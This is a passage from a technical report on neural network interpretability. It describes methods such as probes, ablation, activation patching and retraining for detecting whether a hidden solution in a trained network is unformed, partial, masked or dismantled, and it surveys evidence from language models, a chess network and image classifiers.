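The table also can't separate the effect of width from that of depth, since the wider networks had more layers. Guo and Liu tried four combinations of width and depth, this time testing on rules from the training set. Increasing the width from 64 to 192 raised accuracy from 21% to 46% in two-layer networks, but lowered it from 66% to 51% in six-layer ones. They ran each combination with only one seed, so chance could explain part of this difference.

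Lack of capacity does not explain the poor results of the smallest network. Guo and Liu gave each token direct access to its cell's surroundings in the previous grid, so the network no longer had to learn to connect them with what followed. This added 704 weights to the network of width 64 and raised its accuracy from 25.8% to 99.9%. The largest standard network had about 40 times as many weights but averaged 52.7%.

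## How to test whether a hidden solution has formed

To tell whether a slow solution is unformed, partial, masked or dismantled, researchers combine tests that answer different questions.

| Question | Tests |
|---|---|
| Which solution is dominant? | Conflict inputs, mixture fitting |
| Do parts of the slow solution exist? | Probes, attention measures |
| Is a complete slow solution outweighed? | Ablation, patching |
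| How much does the network still have to learn? | Retraining |
| Did the slow solution exist earlier? | The same tests on saved checkpoints |

### Behavioral tests

The simplest test is to give the network conflict inputs, such as the swapped labels of the Flip test, and count how often it gives each solution's answer. The count shows which solution is dominant, but a network that never gives the slow solution's answer could be in any of the four states. If the test scores only two answers, a result near 50% could come from a network that is guessing or from one with two evenly matched solutions.

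Inputs on which the fast solution favors no answer can reveal more. In the earlier test that counts only the labels 0 and 1, for example, a stored label of 23 favors neither answer. A network can pass this test and still follow the stored label when the two solutions directly conflict. Success on such inputs is good evidence for a masked solution and requires no access to the weights. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fast solution may disrupt the slow one's intermediate steps as well as outweigh its answer.

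Mixture fitting estimates how much each solution contributes to the output. Park and colleagues took the four predictors for the Markov-chain task and looked for the weights that best reproduced the network's probabilities:

minimize the average of (p_network − Σ wₐpₐ)²

Here pₐ is the prediction of algorithm a, and wₐ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The fits were almost perfect. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains, but the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise during training. In a network trained on 128 chains, the weights showed changes of strategy that were not visible in the smoothly falling training loss.

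However, the weights describe the output, not the circuits that produce it. In the first section's two-answer example, the fast solution alone gives B a probability of 0.02, and the slow one alone gives it 0.88. Fitting a mixture of these two predictions to three networks gives the following weights.

| Fast solution adds to A | Slow solution adds to B | Probability of B | Fitted weight of the slow solution |
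|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The slow circuit is equally strong in the top two rows, but its fitted weight falls to zero when the fast solution's contribution doubles. This happens because the network adds the two solutions' logits, and the larger contribution then takes almost all the probability. A weight near zero therefore means that the slow solution has little influence on the output, though its circuit may still be complete. In the bottom row, the slow solution gets a weight of 0.12 even though the network has no slow circuit, because the fast solution is less confident than the fit assumes.

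A high weight also doesn't identify the circuit that produced the output. Gibson and colleagues built simplified networks around a task vector. These networks can't form an induction head, but after training on very many chains, a fit would still assign their output to the pair-generalizing predictor.

### Probes can find unfinished solutions

Internal tests can detect parts of a solution before they affect the output. For example, researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's internal vectors, while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vectors contain that quantity in an easily extracted form.

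Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, used probes to study training plateaus. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph problems, in 18,544 runs. No run repeated an example, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. On six of the tasks, the best loss improved little or slowly over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped steeply.

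Naidu and colleagues trained the probes to detect intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use. When adding two numbers, for example, each digit of the answer depends on two input digits and a carry. Even an untrained network passes along some information about its input, so they compared each probe with one trained on a network with random weights. On several tasks, the probes detected useful quantities before the steep drop in loss, including within single runs. Naidu and colleagues call these *quiet features*.

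To test whether a network uses such a feature, they removed it from the residual stream. If the probe's score for a vector x is w·x + b, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is

x* = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] w

The probe then gives each of the feature's two possible values a probability of 50%. The table shows the effect on addition accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction.

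| Length of each number | Carry removed | Input digit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |

Removing the carry lowered accuracy by 20.3 points in multiplication. In breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph in order of distance from a starting node, removing the list of nodes waiting to be visited lowered accuracy by 43.6 points.

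Naidu and colleagues ran these ablations on networks that mostly solved their tasks, so the results show that finished networks depend on the features, but not whether networks on the plateau already used them. The early probe results are best read as signs of a partial solution. Naidu and colleagues suggest that having some of the intermediate results hardly lowers the loss until the network can combine them into a correct answer.

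At 16 bits, the probe detected the input digit, but removing the detected copy made no difference. The network can't add without the digit, so it presumably had another copy or got the digit by another route. A probe can therefore find information in a place where the network doesn't use it.

A probe may also give a false positive by detecting information that later layers remove. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, layers tend to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote.

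Probes can also make a solution seem to disappear. For many quiet features, the probe's error rose again after the task loss had dropped, although it stayed below the random baseline. Naidu and colleagues suspect that the networks had switched to another representation, so a rise in probe error alone is not evidence that training has removed a circuit.

### Attention measures

For solutions that depend on attention, researchers can measure how much attention goes to the right positions. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) did this in a small transformer with one attention head. The network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and gives the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. For an input starting 5, 9, 14, the output starts 5, 14, 6.

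Early in training, the network copied the first number correctly but mostly repeated a single number after that. Gopalani and Hu call this a partial solution. In this report's terms, it is a fast solution to an easy part of the task, while the circuit that adds neighbors is the slow one. They found similar shortcuts on other tasks. In multi-digit addition, for example, networks first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1 in that task.

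They measured progress with the ratio

attention to the positions needed for the answer / total attention

using absolute values, because this network's attention can be negative. The ratio rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. Much of the increase came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell, so the slow solution was partial during the plateau.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention to test whether it controlled the length of the plateau. Multiplying attention to the needed positions by 10 from the start made the network learn much sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also copied the embeddings and attention weights from a finished network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights, which eliminated the plateau. The plateau remained when they instead froze the finished network's feedforward layer, or its embeddings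 and output layer together. Learning where to attend was therefore the main bottleneck.

An attention pattern can mislead when two solutions share it. In the Markov-chain task, the induction head and pair memorization both need first-layer attention to the previous state, so a high score for that pattern can't show which circuit is forming. Gibson and colleagues therefore also measured whether the second layer attends to matches or spreads its attention over the sequence.

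Near the boundary of 94 chains, each network's peak induction score during training was usually either high or low, and rarely in between. So matching in the second layer rarely stayed half-formed in these networks, although many of them had the first half of the circuit.

### Removing the fast solution

Ablation tests directly for masking. In the example with two answers, removing the fast solution raises the probability of B from 0.12 to 0.88. The restricted loss in the grokking experiments serves a similar purpose by keeping only the slow solution's part of the output.

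The main cause of false negatives is damage to shared parts, such as the second layer, which in-context learning and CIWL both use. Researchers can avoid this by removing individual connections instead of whole layers. Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector passing along one connection with its average over many inputs and measured how much the prediction changed. They then checked that networks restricted to the identified connections, with small adjustments, kept much of their performance.

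An ablation tested on only one kind of input can also miss a solution that works on another. For example, most of the two-stage sorting networks studied by Gatmiry and colleagues needed their second attention layer only for gaps larger than one.

Ablation can also change what the rest of the network does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual-recall prompts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer tended to contribute more to the original answer. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70% of the drop in that logit.

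Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same kind of compensation for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between inputs, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

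Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size before the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by its size amplifies everything else. If the correct logit is 15 and the stream shrinks by 2%, this effect alone adds about 0.3. Zeroing a head's output can distort the stream's size more than replacing it with an average or with the output from another input.

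Compensation after ablation can cause both false negatives and false positives. If other components take over the fast solution's computation, the network keeps outputting A and a masked slow solution stays hidden. Later layers may also raise the logit of B only in response to the ablation, which can make a weak slow solution look complete.

To check for this, researchers can measure what each component adds to the logits before the ablation. If the slow solution is masked, it should already add 2 to B in the intact network. They can also hold all other outputs and the normalization factor fixed while they subtract the fast solution's contribution. This stricter test might miss a complete slow circuit if the fast solution switches that circuit off before it reaches the output.

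### Patching in activations

Patching can test the slow circuit while leaving the fast one in place. Researchers run the network on one input, insert an internal vector from a run on another input, and measure how the logits change. Gibson and colleagues did this with task vectors.

To look for a hidden slow solution, researchers could replace only the vector that would carry its answer. Suppose the replacement comes from an input for which the slow solution would raise the logit of C instead of B. If the solution's circuit is complete, the logit of B should fall by 2 and that of C should rise by 2. The network would still answer A, so a test that recorded only the answer would miss the effect.

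A patch that has no effect is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have patched the wrong place. A patch can also produce misleading effects by combining vectors that never occur together in normal use. McGrath and colleagues found that results from single patches varied a lot, so they averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts.

### Retraining shows how close a solution is

Another test is to continue training from a saved checkpoint on data that only the slow solution can solve. For in-context learning, this data could be the ICL-only sequences with random labels. If the network learns it much faster than a randomly initialized one does, the checkpoint must contain something useful.

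But this may not be the slow solution, because almost any training on similar data gives a network usable embeddings and an output layer. A better control is a network trained only on data that the fast solution can solve, until it performs about as well as the tested network. If the tested network still learns much sooner than the control, it has probably built something more specific to the slow solution.

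Fast learning shows only that the network is close to the solution, because once one half of a circuit is in place, the other half can form quickly. When Gopalani and Hu froze the fully trained attention weights and started the other layers from random values, the network could not solve the task at first, but it learned to do so without a plateau. Similarly, in the character-labeling experiments, a second layer taken from a CIWL-only network sped up in-context learning, although that network had never learned in context.

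Research on *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from trained models, faces the same problem. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erasure often leaves the weights close to their old values. Later training on unrelated material moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as the erasure, which suggests that this training mostly reversed the erasure.

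Retraining can recover knowledge that behavioral tests miss. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a language model's score on certain material fell from 78.9 to zero after unlearning. Special prompts did not bring the material back, but retraining raised the score to 78.2. If the retraining data contain the answers, however, we can't tell whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it again. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret returned after one training step on the secret itself but not after 50 steps on background text.

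*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the retraining text covers the right subject but leaves out the answers to the test questions. If the model can answer them again, the information must have been in its weights. If it can't, the information may still be there, because recovery also depends on the form of the retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models recovered forgotten facts after training on sentences of the same form about other people or things, but not after training on differently worded text about the original people or things.

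Leaving out answers works as a test for separate facts but not for a general method. A network that learns to copy labels from the context for some characters can usually do so for others, whether or not it had the circuit before. A better check for a general method is to limit what training can change. If adjusting one number, such as the strength of the fast solution's output, brings out the slow solution's answers, the slow circuit must already have been in place.

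*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) took small networks that compress a list of features and reconstruct it, and trained the reconstruction stage to suppress one feature. In networks that stored two features in opposite directions, restoring the bias (a constant added to the output) to its value before this training was enough for the network to detect the feature again. A single constant can't contain the method for detecting the feature, so that method must have survived the training.

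A circuit can still be present when a network is slow to relearn the behavior it supports. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks first learned a set of grammar rules and then trained on data that lacked some of those rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules, even while probes could still detect these rules almost perfectly. The networks relearned the lowest level of rules more slowly than untrained networks learned it, because they first had to undo the suppression.

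### A worked protocol

This example combines these tests for a two-layer network that labels characters. The fast solution stores each character's label in the feedforward layers, and the slow one copies labels from the context with an induction head. Character X normally has the label 23. On the conflict input X 24 Y 23 X ?, the network outputs 23.

1. Save checkpoints throughout training. Train several control networks from random weights on data that only the stored labels can solve. Also prepare a network that is known to contain both solutions.
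2. Record the logits on conflict inputs.
3. Measure how much the first layer attends to the previous item, and how much the second layer attends to labels that follow the query's character.
4. Replace the output of the feedforward layers that store the labels with its average over many inputs, holding the other components fixed.
5. Patch the second attention layer's output with one from a sequence where X has a different label, and measure the drop in the logit of 24.
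6. Retrain a copy of the network on sequences with random labels, and compare its learning time with those of the controls and of untrained networks.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the earlier checkpoints.

The table gives invented results for four networks, with only 23 and 24 counted as answers. In this example, untrained networks need 10,000 steps to learn the sequences with random labels, and the controls need about 8,000.

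| Measurement | Unformed | Partial | Masked | Dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 24 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| First-layer attention to the previous item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second-layer attention to the matching label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of 24 without stored labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Drop in the logit of 24 after patching | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
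| Steps to learn random labels | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Highest probability of 24 without stored labels at an earlier checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Only the masked network favors 24 once the stored labels are gone, and the patch confirms that its slow circuit was already contributing to the output. The unformed network has neither attention pattern and takes as long to retrain as the controls.

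The partial and dismantled networks give the same results in every test of the final weights. Both have the first half of an induction head and can learn the second half fairly quickly. Only the earlier checkpoints show that the dismantled network once had a working circuit.

Real results will be less tidy, and the controls help to interpret them. If the network that contains both solutions also scores 0.50 after the ablation, the ablation is probably damaging a part the solutions share, so a score of 0.50 can't rule out masking. If the probability of 24 rises after the ablation but patching has no effect, compensation is a likely explanation. Retraining times are meaningful only relative to the spread among the controls. If the controls take between 6,000 and 10,000 steps, a time of 7,000 is no evidence of a partial circuit.

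The protocol is less able to distinguish partial circuits from dismantled ones when checkpoints are far apart. In the forgetting experiment in the first section, a working circuit fell to chance performance within 200 steps of a change in the data. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a circuit that is lost this quickly could form and disappear between two of them, and the protocol would classify a dismantled solution as partial.

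## Evidence from language models and other large networks

Researchers studying large networks usually can't list the possible solutions in advance or save as many checkpoints as they need. They study models that someone else trained on data that allow many strategies, and the checkpoints may be thousands of steps apart. Each result therefore tends to show only a single state or time course, often for one narrow ability.

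### In-context abilities that fade

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) looked for transience in the MultiBERTs, which are reproductions of Google's language model BERT with public checkpoints. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The task was to tell nouns from adjectives in sentences such as "The dog is happy". A network can store each word's part of speech in its weights or infer it from the word's place in the sentence.

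At each checkpoint, the researchers trained linear probes on ordinary sentences and then applied them to three kinds of test sentence.

| Test sentence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The dog is happy | Accuracy when both strategies agree |
| The happy is dog | Which strategy is dominant |
| The same sentence with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy" | Whether the context alone is enough |

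Anand and colleagues call in-context learning *structural* if the network still succeeds when random vectors replace the words, and *conditional* if it succeeds with words whose vectors it learned in training.

Structural in-context learning disappeared quickly. Probe accuracy on random vectors rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Reliance on context for familiar words faded much more slowly. The researchers measured this reliance as probe accuracy at layer 7 minus probe accuracy on the word vectors alone, which contain no context. The difference shrank to a negligible level, sooner for common words than for rare ones. On the swapped sentences, the network increasingly classified words by their usual part of speech.

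The difference also shrinks when the word vectors themselves come to encode part of speech, so it doesn't show that the network lost the ability to use context. The swapped sentences show that context lost its dominance. The fall to chance on random vectors is stronger evidence of a loss, but the circuit may have survived and only stopped working on vectors unlike those it received in training. In a small network trained on a similar task, structural in-context learning disappeared as the word vectors moved into separate clusters for nouns and adjectives, far from any random vector.

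Anand and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open language models with public checkpoints. The model had to complete this syllogism:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ...

The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model gave Z a higher probability than Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. When X was an untrained vector, accuracy spiked early and then fell below 50%, which means the model favored Y. An induction head would predict Y, because Y followed the earlier "All X are". They did not test whether induction heads were responsible.

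### Resetting the word vectors

To preserve structural in-context learning, Anand and colleagues used *active forgetting*, which replaces all the word vectors with new random ones at regular intervals during training, so the rest of the network can't rely on information stored in them. In a six-layer network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, resetting the vectors every 1,000 steps kept accuracy on unseen vectors nearly perfect, but the network could no longer memorize anything about individual words.

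In *temporary forgetting*, the resets stop after a set number of steps. The network then memorized common words but still used the context for rare and unseen ones. Stronger weight decay did not prevent the loss of structural in-context learning, although it had preserved in-context learning in some of the Omniglot experiments.

A variant also worked on a language model that had already finished training. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 large for 2,000 more steps on sentences from Wikipedia. At each step they replaced about 10% of the words with random vectors, and afterward restored the original word vectors. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen term rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with familiar terms fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary training on the same text left accuracy with unseen terms far below chance.

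The training text was general prose, so the model probably didn't learn to solve syllogisms from it. More likely, it already had most of the necessary circuit, but unfamiliar vectors had kept it from working. Without earlier checkpoints, the experiment can't show whether GPT-2 had ever handled unseen terms well.

### Heads that change function

Part of a model can also lose one function while the model's overall performance improves. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, for instance, the output of these heads causes later layers to produce an opposite.

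To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

Across eight training checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

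Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads. This would resemble the coopetition experiments, in which a new solution reused part of an older circuit. Alternatively, a head might perform both functions, with its induction score falling as its attention spreads over more uses. They consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did considerable damage. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and they did not test whether function-vector heads would still form if induction heads were removed during training.

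The heads that changed function lost their induction behavior, but the models kept other induction heads. The models' *few-shot accuracy*, their accuracy on a task after seeing a few examples, also rose throughout training. In models with more than a billion weights, this accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads. Removing induction heads that did not also carry function vectors lowered it about as little as removing random heads.

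Yin and Steinhardt tested another common measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most of the larger models, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, so a decline in one kind of in-context learning does not necessarily mean a decline in the other.

### When one strategy blocks another

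The clearest evidence from a language model that one strategy can block another comes from an experiment that changed how the model was trained. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer BERT models with a width of 768. In ordinary training, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This *syntactic attention* formed abruptly, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterward, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

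To suppress or encourage syntactic attention, the researchers added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the sum includes the largest attention weight any head gives that pair. A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences.

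| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the loss dropped at around 6,000 steps, much earlier than the steep drop in an ordinary run. They infer that the model had learned another strategy, one that normally competes with syntactic attention. They suggest that this strategy treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words.

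The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. If it ended at 3,000 steps, before the alternative strategy formed, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. If it lasted well past 6,000 steps, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred. The models performed worst when suppression ended while the alternative strategy was forming.

In the small character-labeling network, CIWL helped in-context learning form, but only while CIWL was incomplete. The alternative strategy in BERT may work the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest that the associations a model learns while syntactic attention is briefly suppressed give it better features for building syntactic attention later. Once complete, the alternative seems to leave syntactic attention partial or unformed.

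Brief suppression had a small benefit, which was no longer statistically significant after longer training. The researchers also identified the alternative strategy mainly from its effect on the loss, not by tracing a circuit. However, they showed that early suppression can have effects that last after the original training objective returns. Comparing checkpoints from an ordinary run could not have shown this.

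### Answers masked by later layers

Masking is easier to demonstrate in a large network than transience, because demonstrating it requires only the final weights. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studied a common source of masking. After "Madrid is located in", a model can reasonably guess "the" from the last word alone, but to predict "Spain" it must combine that word with "Madrid".

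The researchers first reproduced this conflict in a two-layer transformer of width 256. After a certain trigger symbol, the next symbol was the correct answer for that sequence half the time and a fixed generic symbol the other half. The network could predict the correct answer only from what had followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. It learned to predict the generic symbol within a few steps and developed an induction head more slowly. When the researchers removed the second feedforward layer from the trained network, the probability of the correct answer rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98.

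A calculation for a simplified one-layer version explains why the feedforward layer learns the generic symbol first. Let α be the share of generic symbols after the trigger, N the number of ordinary symbols, and η the learning rate. After one training step from zero weights, the two layers favor the generic symbol by about

feedforward: ηα

attention: ηα/N

With 65 ordinary symbols, the feedforward layer's signal is 65 times as strong as the attention layer's. The attention layer also averages over many positions, so it needs many more examples before its signal stands out from random variation.

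Language models also seem to learn such word associations first. When given sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", Pythia-1B predicted "the" between training steps 10 and 1,000. It began to prefer the correct name, Mary, only after about 2,000 steps. To see what the feedforward layers contributed, Chen, Bruna and Bietti kept only the strongest components of some of those layers' weight matrices. At step 14,000, this made the correct name 12.3 times as likely as "the", up from 2.3 times.

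On the Madrid prompt, trimming reversed the model's preference.

| Pythia-1B | Probability of "the" | Probability of "Spain" |
|---|---|---|
| Before trimming | 0.499 | 0.079 |
| After trimming | 0.027 | 0.300 |

This is evidence that the model already had the answer and that the association with "the" outweighed it. But "the" isn't wrong, since the full model continues with "the north of Spain", and it answers "Spain" directly if the prompt ends with "in the country of".

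On harder problems, trimming had mixed effects. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 on a set of school math problems from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and the two Llama models in the comparison also did worse after trimming. The trimmed components therefore help the models solve some problems, as well as masking some answers.

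A chess network provides more detailed evidence of masking. In the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer suggests moves and a search algorithm examines them. Earlier researchers had found that the transformer itself performs *look-ahead*, meaning it represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether look-ahead determines the transformer's choice when search is turned off.

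The network has 15 layers. To find the move favored after each layer, the researchers removed the contributions of all later layers and read the output. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the full network chose another. They selected 8,648 such puzzles in which the network could also follow the winning line, meaning that it gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played.

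Several tests showed that look-ahead was working in these puzzles. One test examined an attention head that carries information from the target square of the player's next move in the line back to that of the first move. Cutting this link often lowered the odds of the correct first move, and in 61.6% of the puzzles it had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other links in that head. A probe could also identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved.

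The final layers then overrode the solution. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feedforward layer must have displaced it. Most of the winning lines (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network's output was a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play that is sensible in most positions.

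To test this explanation, they shifted the network's internal vectors at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so a recovered answer alone does not prove that the answer was already present. The evidence for masking rests on this result together with the layer-by-layer readings and the look-ahead tests.

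The training objective does not seem to explain the mistakes. The network learns to imitate the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. If these positions had appeared in training, the objective would have favored that move.

This shows masking at the end of training but not how it arose. The researchers did not examine the network during training, so the preference for safe play may have formed before, after or alongside look-ahead.

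Image classifiers can hide useful features in a similar way. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) trained networks on data with a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. In one dataset, 127 of every 128 photographs had a handwritten digit in the corner that matched the class. When the digit was no longer informative, a small vision transformer misclassified 17.5% of images, compared with 3.4% for one trained without the shortcut.

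To find which layers were responsible, they trained pairs of networks in parallel. The two networks in each pair shared some layers, and the remaining layers learned from clean images in one network and from images with the shortcut in the other. They concluded that earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut and later layers mostly "forget" core features, such as the shape of the object. "Earlier" and "later" refer to depth in the network, not to time during training. "Forget" means that a network trained with the shortcut does worse than one trained without it, not that it lost something it once had.

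Their measurements also suggest that most of the core features survived in the earlier layers and that the final layer had learned to rely on the shortcut. When only the transformer's final layer learned from clean images and all the others learned from images with the digit, about a fifth of the extra errors remained. Across the four architectures and three datasets, the share was between 12% and 33% when the shortcut was common. All these networks had previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have had many core features before the shortcut appeared in their training data.

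### Does in-context learning fade in large-scale pretraining?

None of these studies shows a general, lasting loss of in-context learning during large-scale pretraining. Checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly show the models gaining new abilities and keeping them.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. At the first checkpoint tested, after 10,000 steps, both could copy a label that appeared repeatedly in the prompt. Only the larger model learned to find a label that appeared just once, by matching the class of the query, and it learned this much later. It could do so after 630 billion tokens of training text and still could after 3.9 trillion.

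*Composition*, a harder kind of in-context learning in which the model builds a new answer from the examples instead of copying one, was still improving at that point. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the larger OLMo-2 model ranked the correct answer first on 53% of prompts at the end of its main training stage and on 64% after 5 billion more tokens. The data mixture also changed between these checkpoints, so additional training may not be the only reason for the gain.

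Partial solutions also occur at this scale. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tests how the same model looks up facts stated in its prompt. After training on 17 billion tokens, the model chose the right fact among four 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing. But its internal vectors were already partly organized by the order in which the prompt mentioned the facts. The model later used this order to find the answer.

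The strongest sign of instability comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. One test uses arithmetic examples whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the next question is 68 − 60, a model that continues the pattern answers with the next number in the series, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8.

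| Tokens of training | Accuracy of OLMo3-32B |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

The models also switched back and forth when the examples in the prompt had reversed labels, such as "negative" for favorable film reviews, while their accuracy on ten standard sets of questions stayed stable. These switches don't look like a general loss of in-context learning, because switches on different conflict tests were often only weakly related, even between two collections of film reviews.

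Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training data determine which ones dominate. In a small test, they continued training OLMo3-32B on data selected from parts of the original run that had favored either following the pattern or doing arithmetic. Each selection moved the model steadily toward the behavior it had favored, while a model trained on randomly chosen data kept switching. The quick recovery in the table suggests that the arithmetic circuit was masked rather than dismantled, but the researchers measured only outputs, so the model could also have lost part of the circuit and relearned it.

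Diverse training data may explain why in-context learning persists overall in language models. In the Omniglot experiments, the model could eventually answer every training sequence using labels stored in its weights. Language-model training text keeps introducing new names, private facts and invented terms that aren't stored in the weights, so circuits that use the context keep lowering the loss. The variety of topics and tasks in ordinary text should also slow memorization, as greater task diversity did in the regression and Markov-chain experiments.

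Ambiguous words may also help preserve a network's use of context, even on inputs that do not require it. In the small part-of-speech task of Anand and colleagues, some words could be either nouns or adjectives, so stored information about a word was not always enough to classify it. When 1% of words were ambiguous, the network memorized nearly all the others. At 10% it used a mixture of strategies, and at 50% it relied on context even for unambiguous words.

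Mixing data does not always have this effect. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, adding sequences that required recalling labels stored in the weights made in-context learning decline. The outcome probably depends on how often the context provides information that the weights can't. Researchers could test this at scale by training identical language models on equal amounts of text, varying how much of the text repeats and how often it introduces new names and facts, and tracking few-shot accuracy and performance on unseen words throughout training.
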